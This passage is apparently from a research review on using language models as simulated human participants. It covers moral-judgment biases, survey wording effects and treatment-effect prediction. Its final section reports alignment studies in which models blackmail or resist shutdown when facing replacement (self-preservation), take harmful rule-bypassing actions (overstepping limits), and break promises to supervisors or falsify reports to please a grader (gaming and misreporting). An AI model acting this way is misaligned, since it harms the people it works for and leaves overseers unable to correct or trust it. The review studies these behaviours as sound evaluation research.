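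Results were similar for self-driving dilemmas, in which a car must hit one group or another, though models and people disagreed less about the direction of preferences. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people in some respects. The models' preferences tended to be more rigid than people's.

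### Doing nothing and saying no

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides the best evidence on how both models and people respond when a moral question is reworded without changing its meaning. The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 either to decide as a person would or to advise someone. In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample faced the same 22 dilemmas as the models. Two more studies, with 474 and 491 people, replicated the main findings. The last of these used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

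People often judge harm they cause by acting more severely than harm they allow, which psychologists call omission bias. To measure it, researchers compare a version of a dilemma in which the better outcome requires acting with one in which it requires doing nothing. In moral dilemmas, the models showed this bias more strongly than people did.

Changing the wording of questions about helping others changed how closely four models matched people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the helpful option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action. But when helping meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that benefits many people, they chose it 99.25% of the time on average.

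Cheung and colleagues also found that most models leaned toward answering "no". Suppose your roommate needs help while you are on an important call. Someone who answers "no" to "Do you leave the call to help?" should answer "yes" to "Do you stay on the call?" A model that answers "no" to both gives opposite advice. The gap between the two phrasings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models, according to 404 Media.

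Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that a version of Llama 3.1 without chatbot training showed neither bias. Cheung and colleagues therefore think both biases probably come from post-training.

### Why a model says no

A model may answer "no" because it favors the word itself, favors the position where that option is listed, or tends to reject whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes in ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million answers.

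Let d be the probability that a model endorses an action when "yes" endorses it, minus the probability when "no" does. A model whose view doesn't depend on the phrasing has d = 0, and one that always answers "no" has d = −1. Huang measured d with "yes" printed first (d₁) and with "no" printed first (d₂), then split the result:

pull of the word = (d₁ + d₂)/2

pull of the position = (d₁ − d₂)/2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, d₁ was −0.91. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, which implies that d₂ was −0.49. The model tended to choose "no" and, less strongly, whichever option came last. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the neutral labels A and B, the model showed no clear tendency to accept or reject what the question proposed.

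GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had the opposite problem. Its d₁ was only −0.08, so it would pass a test that just flips the question. But with neutral labels, it leaned toward accepting whatever the question proposed, by 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. Claude Opus 5, at its highest reasoning setting, had only small biases of every kind, so large ones are not inevitable. The study had no human participants, so it can't show which of these patterns is closest to people's.

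These biases can also distort tests that change a question's meaning. If a model answers "no" to nearly everything, changing the facts of a dilemma will seem to have no effect on its judgment. Huang found that numerical ratings were much steadier. Across logically equivalent ways of asking for a rating, a model's judgment of a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. Free-text answers, classified by a second model, mostly agreed with the ratings.

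### Survey wording that moves people

Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content. This tendency, called acquiescence bias, shifts answers by about 10%, according to one estimate.

Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) were the first to test language models explicitly for acquiescence, along with four other effects that survey wording has on people. For example, they replaced a choice between being "more of a sharer" or "receiver" of news with a question that began "wouldn't you say". Braun (2025) reports in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* that the models, from the generation of GPT-3 and Llama 2, changed their answers with the wording but in no consistent direction. Braun objects that a question starting "wouldn't you say" is ambiguous and has its own effect on people, so the test may have missed a real bias.

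He ran a larger test with five later models and questions about legal texts. A neutral question offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, all five models chose the first option less often when it became the "yes" answer, which is the opposite of acquiescence. GPT-4o chose it 2,129 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version and 1,249 times in the yes/no version. The German and Polish questions showed no clear pattern.

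Braun concludes that the models were biased toward the word "no", whatever it meant, but his counts don't fit this well. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" accepts the clause, so this bias should have made the models accept more clauses. Instead, all five models accepted fewer clauses in this version too (1,476 for GPT-4o). A tendency to reject the statement explains both results better. The neutral version also listed "valid" first, so the models may have favored the first option there.

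Either way, the models did not lean toward agreement the way people do in surveys. But Braun did not test people, and most of his questions have correct answers, whereas acquiescence is usually a concern with opinion questions. People might not lean toward agreement on his questions either.

Some changes affect models even though people would have no obvious reason to respond to them. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral choices changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that this undermines earlier conclusions about how closely models' moral judgments match people's. Comparisons of treatment effects should at least average over several labels and orders, so that a formatting effect isn't mistaken for a response to the intervention.

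### Credibility labels on news headlines

Adding information to a survey question gives people a good reason to change their answers. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, compared how people and three models responded to such an addition. In their experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. A randomly chosen group also saw an AI-generated label on each headline, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". Each model answered as each participant, given that person's political affiliation, other available personal details, and the same headlines and labels.

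The labels raised average ratings among people and in all three models, but by far the most in Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters. With differences linked to political affiliation set aside, the labels explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, 0.1% in Gemma 2's and 16.8% in Llama 3.2's. They raised people's ratings by roughly 0.1 standard deviations and Llama's by roughly 0.9.

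The average effect on people is small partly because it combines labels that should raise a rating with labels that should lower it. A model could change its ratings too much for both kinds of label and still match the average. Hoq and Weninger therefore also compared the models' changes with people's for 63 combinations of headline, label and political group. The correlation was 0.86 for GPT-5.2, 0.85 for Gemma and 0.72 for Llama. GPT-5.2's changes were also close to people's in size, while Gemma's were too small.

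The models differed most in how politics affected the ratings. People rated headlines that favored their own side about 0.5 points higher than headlines that favored the other side. The gap was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma and essentially zero for Llama. Among people, the effect of the labels also depended slightly on political affiliation. It depended on affiliation several times more strongly in Gemma and Llama, and negligibly in GPT-5.2. All three models could have predicted that labels raise ratings on average, but none could have predicted how much the effect differs between liberals and conservatives.

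## Comparisons with archives of randomized experiments

Researchers have tested how well models predict responses to many different interventions by having them answer in place of the participants in dozens of past randomized experiments, then comparing the simulated effects with the real ones. Most of these comparisons score only the effects, so they can't show whether a model that fits baseline behavior better also predicts effects better. A study of climate messages measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated answers and found almost no connection between them.

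### Realistic answers with inaccurate effects

Zonghan Li and Feng Ji, in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used a randomized experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. In one message, participants read that 99% of climate scientists attribute climate change mainly to human activity. In another, they were asked to write themselves a letter from the future. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured by a task through which participants could get up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji put all three on a scale from 0 to 100.

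Three small, older models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received the profile of each real participant, including age, country, education and political views. If the person had seen a message, the prompt included it. Each model answered as that person. The individual error is the average distance between a simulated answer and the real person's answer. The effect error is the distance between the simulated and real treatment effects, calculated for each message in each country.

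Li and Ji also predicted the outcomes with two simple regressions that used the same background information. The table averages over the three models and over the two regressions:

| | Individual error: models | Individual error: regressions | Effect error: models | Effect error: regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 16.7 | 15.3 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| Policy support | 16.2 | 14.0 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Action | 42.0 | 40.6 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
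| All three | 25.0 | 23.3 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

Overall, the models' individual errors were 1.07 times as large as the regressions', but their effect errors were 2.10 times as large. Gemini, however, was close to the regressions on policy support, with an effect error of 3.3 points compared with their 2.9.

The two ratios can differ this much because individual error mostly reflects differences between people that a short profile can't predict. Suppose people's answers are normally distributed around the model's predictions, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the predictions are 5 points too high on average, the individual error rises only from about 16.0 to 16.5. But if they are too high only for people who see the message, the predicted treatment effect is off by the full 5 points.

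Countries with smaller individual errors did not reliably have smaller effect errors. The rank correlation between the two was 0.10 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.19), where 1 would mean that both put the countries in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. For GPT-4o mini, three of the ten countries with the smallest individual errors were also among the ten with the smallest effect errors, compared with between one and two expected by chance.

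Noise in the human data probably lowered this correlation. The experiment had 12 groups in each of 62 countries, with about 80 people per group. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the observed effect of a message in one country will differ from the true effect by about 2.5 points on average. Even a perfect simulation would then show an effect error of that size. The low correlation is good evidence that realism did not help identify the countries with accurate estimates in this experiment, but the underlying relationship could be somewhat stronger.

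### Did the regressions predict effects near zero?

The regressions could have achieved small effect errors without any information about how people respond to messages. Suppose Li and Ji fitted one regression to everybody, using only background traits. Random assignment gives every group a similar mix of people, so the regression would predict nearly the same average for each group, and therefore effects close to zero. In practice it would be a zero reference, which does well when effects are as small as they were for these messages.

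Li and Ji describe the fitting in two incompatible ways. In their methods section, they fit a separate regression for each message and for the group that saw no message. In a note to their table of results, they fit regressions to the pooled records of all 12 groups. Under the first description, the regressions were fitted to data from people who had seen the message, and the models had no such data. Under the second, the predicted effects must have been near zero. The second is more likely to be right because it accompanies the reported numbers, but the paper does not score a prediction of zero effect, which would settle the matter.

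The meaning of the 2.10 depends on the answer. If the regressions predicted almost no effect, the models did worse than assuming that climate messages do nothing. If the regressions were fitted group by group, the models did worse than a method that had already used the outcome data, which is a much less damaging result.

### Choosing a prompt by its fit

Researchers who simulate a new intervention have no human effect to check against, so they might choose the prompt that gives the most realistic answers. Li and Ji tested this strategy on 5,093 participants who had seen no message. Of five additions to the basic prompt, showing the model the answers of six similar people from the same country reduced individual error the most, from 23.8 to 22.9 points.

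When Li and Ji used the prompt for the whole experiment, effect errors rose in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. Claude's effect error for action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points, almost half the scale. The errors rose even though the six examples came from people in the same experimental group as the simulated participant. The prompt for simulated participants who read a message therefore included real answers from people who had read it. A researcher testing a new message would not have those answers.

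Another prompt told the models to first infer the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation. This prompt hardly changed the individual error on the sample, but it lowered effect errors in 8 of the 9 combinations. Each model's overall effect error fell to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, still above the regressions' 4.3.

Li and Ji repeated the comparison on two other climate experiments, with less consistent results:

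| Experiment | Prompt | Individual error | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countering disinformation, 12 countries | Basic | 28.1 | 26.5 |
| | With examples | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| | Values first | 29.7 | 4.3 |
| Scientific consensus, 27 countries | Basic | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| | With examples | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| | Values first | 11.5 | 2.9 |

The examples reduced both kinds of error in the disinformation experiment but made almost no difference in the consensus experiment. The contrast with the regressions did not recur in either experiment. The models did worse than the regressions on both measures in the disinformation experiment and about as well on both in the consensus experiment. In both experiments, the prompt with the least realistic answers gave the most accurate effects. Choosing the prompt with the most realistic answers would have missed the one with the most accurate effects in all three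 experiments, but it would have made the effects clearly less accurate in only one.

The prompts also reduced GPT-4o mini's individual errors more in OECD countries, most of which are rich, and in countries with more internet access and less inequality. Its effect errors showed no such pattern, so a researcher could not assume that the countries where individual errors fell most also had better estimates of a message's effect.

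### Tying actions too closely to attitudes

The errors seem to arise partly because the models' simulated answers link belief and action too closely. Among the human participants, belief in climate change and action had a correlation of only 0.11. In GPT-4o mini's simulated answers, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt that inferred values first, even though the model answered the questions about belief and action separately. A simulation with such a strong correlation will tend to predict a change in action even when a message changes only people's beliefs.

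Li and Ji then edited three of the messages to see what GPT-4o mini was responding to. One edit removed the persuasive content and another reversed it, so that the scientists blamed natural cycles instead of human activity. Simulated attitudes generally followed the argument. Reversing the scientists' message cut the model's overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.5 points. Simulated actions followed no clear pattern. For the same message, their error rose by 3.5 points when the persuasive content was removed and fell by 1.3 points when it was reversed. No people read the edited messages, so these results show that the simulated actions did not follow the argument, but they do not show how much human actions would have changed.

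The tight link between belief and action in the model's predictions explains only some of the errors. When Li and Ji told the model to infer views and behavior separately, its errors in predicting the effect on action grew by 2.3 to 3.4 points for all three messages. A reminder that behavior often changes less than views reduced the error for one message, made no real difference for another and added 8.1 points for the third. The prompt that had the model infer values first produced the tightest link and the smallest overall errors in predicted effects. Li and Ji think the models also lack a good representation of how a particular message changes what people do.

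They combine these checks into a diagnostic framework with three steps:

1. Measure realism and effect errors on the same simulated answers, using an experiment whose human effects are known.
2. Find where the two diverge by separating the results by outcome, intervention, prompt and population.
3. Look for causes by editing the intervention and by comparing the links between outcomes in the simulated and human data.

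The second step is useful because the two errors have different sources. In the main experiment, the type of outcome accounted for at least 92.8% of the variation in individual error, and the choice of prompt for less than 1%. But the prompt and its interaction with the type of outcome accounted for 21% to 65% of the variation in effect error. A tester who looked only at individual errors would have concluded that the prompt hardly matters. Li and Ji present the framework as a way to find failures, not to certify a simulation. Like Hullman and colleagues, they would use unchecked simulations mainly for exploration.

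### Predicting 70 survey experiments

The best evidence that a model can anticipate people's responses comes from *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative US samples, covering 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. They asked GPT-4 to estimate how hypothetical Americans would respond, giving it descriptions of those people and the experimental materials. They then subtracted the average simulated answer in one condition from the average in another.

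The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85. Memory of published results is unlikely to explain this, because the correlation stayed high for experiments that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. Several open models also did well.

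Correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 still did about as well as pooled experts. A megastudy tests many interventions on the same outcome, such as different messages that all encourage vaccination. These interventions often have similar effects, so errors of a given size lower the correlation more than in a varied archive. Li and Ji's 11 climate messages are closer to this harder case.

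The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the study, says GPT-4's inflated effects were about twice the real size. He also notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples.

### How a high correlation can hide wrong sizes

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so multiplying one set by a positive constant does not change it. Suppose four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is a perfect 1. But the predictions are wrong by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, the same errors as a reference that predicts zero effect for every message.

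More generally, let r be the correlation and q the standard deviation of the predicted effects divided by that of the real ones. If both sets of effects average zero, then

(model's mean squared error) / (zero reference's mean squared error) = 1 − 2rq + q²

With a correlation of r = 0.85 and q = 1, the ratio is 0.30, so the model is much better than the zero reference. With the same correlation but q = 1.7, the ratio is 1 − 2.89 + 2.89 = 1, so the model is no better than predicting no effect for every treatment. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reports that in Ashokkumar and colleagues' archive, the squared error of GPT-4's raw predictions was only 10% below that of a zero reference, but 66% below it after rescaling.

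GPT-4's predictions therefore contain a lot of information about which interventions work better, but researchers need human data to estimate how large the effects are. The inflation doesn't affect the ranking of interventions, but it matters when choosing how many participants to recruit, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A study planned around effects twice their true size would have a quarter of the participants it needs.

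This also makes the two archive studies easier to reconcile. Li and Ji scored how far each simulated effect was from the real one, while the main result from the US archive is a correlation. A model that doubles every effect would score badly on Li and Ji's measure but still correlate perfectly with the real effects.

### Replicating published findings

Another common score is the share of published findings that a simulation reproduces. In *Can AI replace human subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) used GPT-4 in place of the participants in 154 psychology experiments, with 618 main effects and 138 interactions. A main effect is an intervention's average effect across the other conditions. An interaction is a difference in that effect between conditions, as when a discount attracts new customers but not regular ones.

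GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects and 47% of the interactions, according to a summary in *The AI interviewer*. For the later version, published in 2025, Hoq and Weninger give 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions. The lower figures for interactions suggest that models have more trouble predicting when an effect will change than whether it exists. But interactions are also harder to estimate in people, so some of the original findings may have been wrong.

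Results also varied with topics such as race and gender. In the later version, which is the comparison of 156 experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, simulated effects were too large, and up to 83% of the non-significant human effects were significant in the simulations. The models reproduced the main effects about as often, so a significant simulated result is very weak evidence that people would respond at all. The direction of the result is more informative, because a model that guessed would get the direction of a real effect wrong half the time.

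Simulated participants who are too alike could produce both problems. Researchers often report an effect as the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. Suppose a message raises ratings by 0.3 points among both people and simulated participants, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for people and 0.5 for the model. The standardized effect is then 0.2 for people and 0.6 for the model. With 100 participants in each group, only the simulated result would be statistically significant, although the message changed both averages by the same amount. Comparing effects in the original units would avoid this error, but it would not correct a model whose average answer really does change more than people's.

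The replication rate also depends on which findings are in the archive. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) tested findings from published media research and reproduced large effects more often than small ones. This may be because models have difficulty with subtle interventions. But small published effects are also more likely to be false, so a simulation that doesn't reproduce them may be right.

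Language models have done less well on field experiments, which take place in ordinary life instead of a laboratory or survey. In *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 papers from marketing and information systems. GPT-4 had to choose between each paper's real conclusion, the reverse, and no relationship. It was right 66% of the time, while guessing would give 33%. When it played the participants instead, its accuracy was 47.9%.

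This ordering matches what Zheng and colleagues found with newer models, but the participant score is rough because each version of an experiment ran only five times. The accuracy of the forecasts also varied widely between papers. GPT-4 always chose correctly for a paper on how online recommendations affect what people will pay, and never for one on how popularity information affects choices. Average accuracy over an archive is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will predict the effect of a new intervention.

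### Matching effects without matching the distribution

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, 2025) found roughly the reverse of Li and Ji's result. They had models repeat nine laboratory experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order or what minimum price to set in an auction. Several research groups had already repeated these experiments with people at different sites as part of a large project, so the human effects were unusually well established.

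The models, which included GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, reproduced most of the effects, often matching both their direction and their statistical significance. For example, people order more stock when they finance it themselves than when customers do, and the models showed this pattern too. None of the models used a separate reasoning mode.

The distributions of answers matched much less closely. Zhang and colleagues compared them using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change needed to turn one group's answers into the other's. Suppose four people order 2, 6, 10 and 14 units, and a model orders 8 units four times. Both average 8, but the distance is (6 + 2 + 2 + 6)/4 = 4. If a new payment scheme raises every order by 2 units, the effect is identical for people and the model, and the distance is still 4. In the experiments, the distances were often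 large even for the strongest models. An important cause was that the models' answers varied too much or too little.

Together with Li and Ji's results, this shows that either kind of match can occur without the other. The two studies' findings are not exact opposites, though. Zhang and colleagues used a hypothesis test to decide whether an effect was reproduced, and a model can pass that test with an effect of the wrong size. Their distance measure also covers the whole distribution, so a model can score badly on it even if its average is right.

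Zhang and colleagues often brought the distributions closer without retraining. Asking a model to reason step by step helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Adjusting settings such as temperature worked more consistently and sometimes made small models perform as well as large ones. Those settings mainly control how varied the answers are, so there is little reason to expect that adjusting them would make predicted treatment effects more accurate.

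Training on experiments is more promising. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on people's answers from 210 experiments and improved the match to human distributions in studies outside the training data. The training data include answers given under interventions, so Persson and colleagues' framework suggests that they should also help models predict effects. The closer match to human distributions cannot confirm this by itself, because Li and Ji's example-based prompt also made answers more realistic but made most of the effects less accurate.

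## Alignment tests that vary the situation, and what is seen in use

An alignment test that uses only one version of a scenario measures a baseline, however dramatic the scenario. Suppose a model that faces replacement leaks a confidential file in 30% of runs. The threat of replacement may be causing the leaks, or the model may leak the file just as often without the threat. Testers can find out only by also running the scenario without the threat.

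*Agentic misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) varied whether a model's goals conflicted with those of the people it worked for and whether it faced replacement. Goal conflict and the threat of replacement both increased harmful behavior, including blackmail. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

A lower rate of blackmail also has more than one explanation. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which a new model interferes with its own shutdown less often than older models do. The new model may have become less inclined to protect itself, or less willing to interfere with any process that people set up. The two explanations predict different behavior when a threat doesn't resemble a shutdown. A more direct test of self-protection compares the model's behavior in a version of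 the test where interference would work and one where it wouldn't.

Varying the scenario can still mislead if researchers first adjust it until the model misbehaves, as Lynch and colleagues did. Suppose a scenario includes a threat, and researchers reword the scenario until the model misbehaves in 30% of runs. That rate will depend partly on quirks of the final wording. Removing the threat changes the wording again, so the rate will probably fall even if the threat itself had no effect.

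### Twelve factors in eleven workplaces

At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 simulated workplaces from six basic scenarios. In these, a model might sort email, choose which messages an executive sees or review security alerts. Each workplace gives the model an opportunity for what they call unsanctioned behavior, which means violating norms or human intentions on its own initiative. For example, it could suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the AI, or mark a report of a security incident as spam. Another model, GPT-5, checked each run against a written description of the behavior.

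The researchers varied 12 factors. They call the first six in this table strategic because these change what a model pursuing a goal would gain or risk by misbehaving.

| Factor | What varied | Effect on unsanctioned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the prompt gives the model a goal | Among the four largest, usually an increase |
| Goal conflict | Whether people's goals clash with the model's | Among the four largest, usually an increase |
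| Threat | Whether the model or another AI faces replacement or restriction | Smaller, with a less consistent direction |
| Oversight | Whether a person will review the model's actions | Smaller, with an even less consistent direction |
| Efficacy | Whether the behavior would achieve its purpose | Small |
| Privacy of reasoning | Whether people can supposedly read the model's reasoning | Smaller, with a less consistent direction |
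| Instruction about misalignment | From encouraging creativity to forbidding misaligned behavior | Among the four largest, usually as instructed |
| Instruction about independence | From acting alone to consulting people | Among the four largest, usually as instructed |
| Instruction about reasoning | How to think about the task | Smaller |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material the workplace contains | Direction depends on the developer |
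| Date | When the scenario takes place | No consistent direction |
| Reasoning tag | The label the model puts around its reasoning | Very small |

In each run, the researchers drew the value of every factor at random, independently of the others. A run with a goal conflict was therefore no more likely to include a threat than a run without one, which made it possible to estimate each effect separately. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and fitted this formula:

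P(unsanctioned behavior) = 1/(1 + exp(−b − c₁ − c₂ − … − c₁₂))

Here b is a particular model's starting tendency in a particular workplace, and each c is the contribution of one factor. The contributions are easiest to read as odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Adding 0.69 to the sum of contributions doubles the odds, which raises a rate of 5% to 9.5% and a rate of 50% to 67%.

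Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. But in the example above, the same odds ratio corresponds to treatment effects of 4.5 and 17 percentage points. Two systems with different baselines can therefore match on one scale and differ on the other.

Models typically did nothing unsanctioned in the first versions of the workplaces, so these researchers also had to adjust their scenarios. To avoid tailoring the wording to one condition, they tried each adjustment on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. This makes the comparison between factors more trustworthy, but the researchers still tuned the workplaces to produce misbehavior, and the effects may differ in ordinary workplaces.

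### What the twelve factors explain

Goal instructions and goal conflicts gave the most consistent results. The researchers also fitted the formula separately to each model in each workplace, and 92% of the clear effects of these two factors were increases in unsanctioned behavior. This is good evidence that the direction of the effect isn't peculiar to one model or scenario.

To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each improved the formula's fit to the data. Let A be the improvement from the strategic factors alone, B the improvement from the others alone, and C the improvement from all 12. The share they credit to the strategic factors is

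(A − B + C)/(2C)

With invented values of A = 30, B = 20 and C = 45, the share is 55/90, or 61%. The real share was slightly over half on average, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It did not clearly rise or fall with model capability.

A model that misbehaves to achieve something should do so less when it knows the attempt will fail. Whether the action could succeed had a small effect on the models' behavior, which is some evidence that they were not strongly driven by consequences. But the models may have missed the clue that an action would fail. It could be as minor as a meeting in a calendar, while goal conflicts and threats often took up several paragraphs of the scenario.

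More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, especially the Claude 4.5 models, but this apparent trend depends heavily on one workplace. In it, a user tells the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as an unsanctioned action. The Claude 4.5 models practically always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which may be sensible. This workplace accounted for 344 of Claude Opus 4.5's 532 unsanctioned actions in the whole study.

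When the researchers left out the four workplaces where the right behavior was most debatable, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller in the more capable half of the models. Most other effects hardly changed. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence that goal conflict matters in general than that it matters more in advanced models.

Another of the debatable workplaces shows that a high rate can mean little. Models had to review records of other runs for cheating, and Llama 3.3 70B recommended going ahead despite the cheating in 7,107 of 7,118 runs. Many models hadn't read all the records, so carelessness or confusion could explain much of this.

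### Changing stakes, feedback and responsibility

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 16 dilemmas in finance, healthcare, coding and cybersecurity. In one dilemma, reporting a past diagnostic error could lead to the model's deactivation. The model could choose among three acceptable and three harmful actions over several turns. GPT-5.1 ended with a harmful action in 22.4% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 98.2%.

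These high rates partly reflect obedience. The standard prompt told the model to put one party's interests first, even if that meant bypassing restrictions. A milder prompt that only asked the model to create value for that party cut one model's rate from 70.3% to 44.2%. The researchers describe the difference between the prompts as a change in the clarity of the goal, but the milder prompt also removed an instruction to break rules.

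Two experiments with the model Qwen3-235B varied four other features: the stakes, the strictness of the feedback after a harmful action, the ethical theory in the prompt, and who would bear responsibility. The main experiment started from moderate feedback, in which the system warned the model but let the action proceed. An earlier one started from strict feedback, in which the system refused the action.

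| Change from the baseline | Main experiment (baseline 70.3%) | Earlier experiment (baseline 79.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low instead of high stakes | +17.9 points | −11.3 points |
| Weak feedback | +28.4 | +13.8 |
| Milder goal | −26.1 | −18.0 |
| Model responsible | −12.7 | −16.9 |
| User responsible | +6.6 | +8.5 |
| Utilitarian ethics (maximize total welfare) | +28.4 | −22.9 |
| Rule-based ethics | −4.7 | −7.8 |
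| Virtue ethics | +22.6 | −9.8 |

Five of the eight changes had effects in the same direction in both experiments, but the effects of lower stakes, utilitarian ethics and virtue ethics reversed. Wang and colleagues suggest that feedback determines how the model responds to the other features. For example, a model weighing costs and benefits may comply when the system blocks harmful actions, but may justify breaking a rule for the greater good when feedback is weaker.

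The paper's figures cast doubt on this explanation. The two experiments share two settings, which should have produced similar rates. With strict feedback and everything else at baseline, the rate was 64.1% in the main experiment and 79.7% in the earlier one. With moderate feedback, the rates were 70.3% and 90.8%. Something other than the feedback must have differed between the experiments, and it could also have caused the reversals.

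Some of the changes also altered more than one thing. The researchers varied the stakes by generating new background stories, which may have differed in other ways. The message that made the model responsible also warned that it might lose privileges or face termination, so that threat could explain the lower rate.

Even so, the reversals are a reason to test combinations of factors. The formula in *Propensity Inference* assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other factors. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for exceptions involving efficacy and found no statistically significant ones, but they did not test other combinations. If feedback really does reverse the effect of lower stakes, the average over both kinds of feedback could be close to zero even if the effect is large in each case.

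### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

Developers train many recent models with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. This can produce a model that tries to do what its developers intend, or one that tries to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, both models act the same way and get the same scores. This is a practical example of the problem that different goals can produce the same behavior.

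Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only the preferences, so the models had no example of AI behavior to imitate.

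The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If the first copy used double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A positive gap means the model followed the grader, and a negative gap means it followed its users.

The test needs two opposed preferences because, if the documents described only the grader's preference, a well-meaning model might infer that users want the same thing. The researchers tried this simpler version on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it failed to identify that party. They also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might not believe them or might recognize the question as a test.

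To check the method, they trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, possibly because its training had been less effective.

Højmark and colleagues then tested four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. In conflicts between two of those other parties, the gap changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later stages had just learned more from the documents, since that should have widened every gap. The increase was clear in two of the four main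 evaluations, but smaller and less certain in the other two.

The method revealed a more serious difference when the documents were about honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would respect a restriction, and could finish the work only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described leaders who want honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other set reversed these preferences.

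| Share of runs with a broken promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early training stage | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late training stage | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early stage and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late stage. In a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, the effect was also small at the early stage and large at the late stage.

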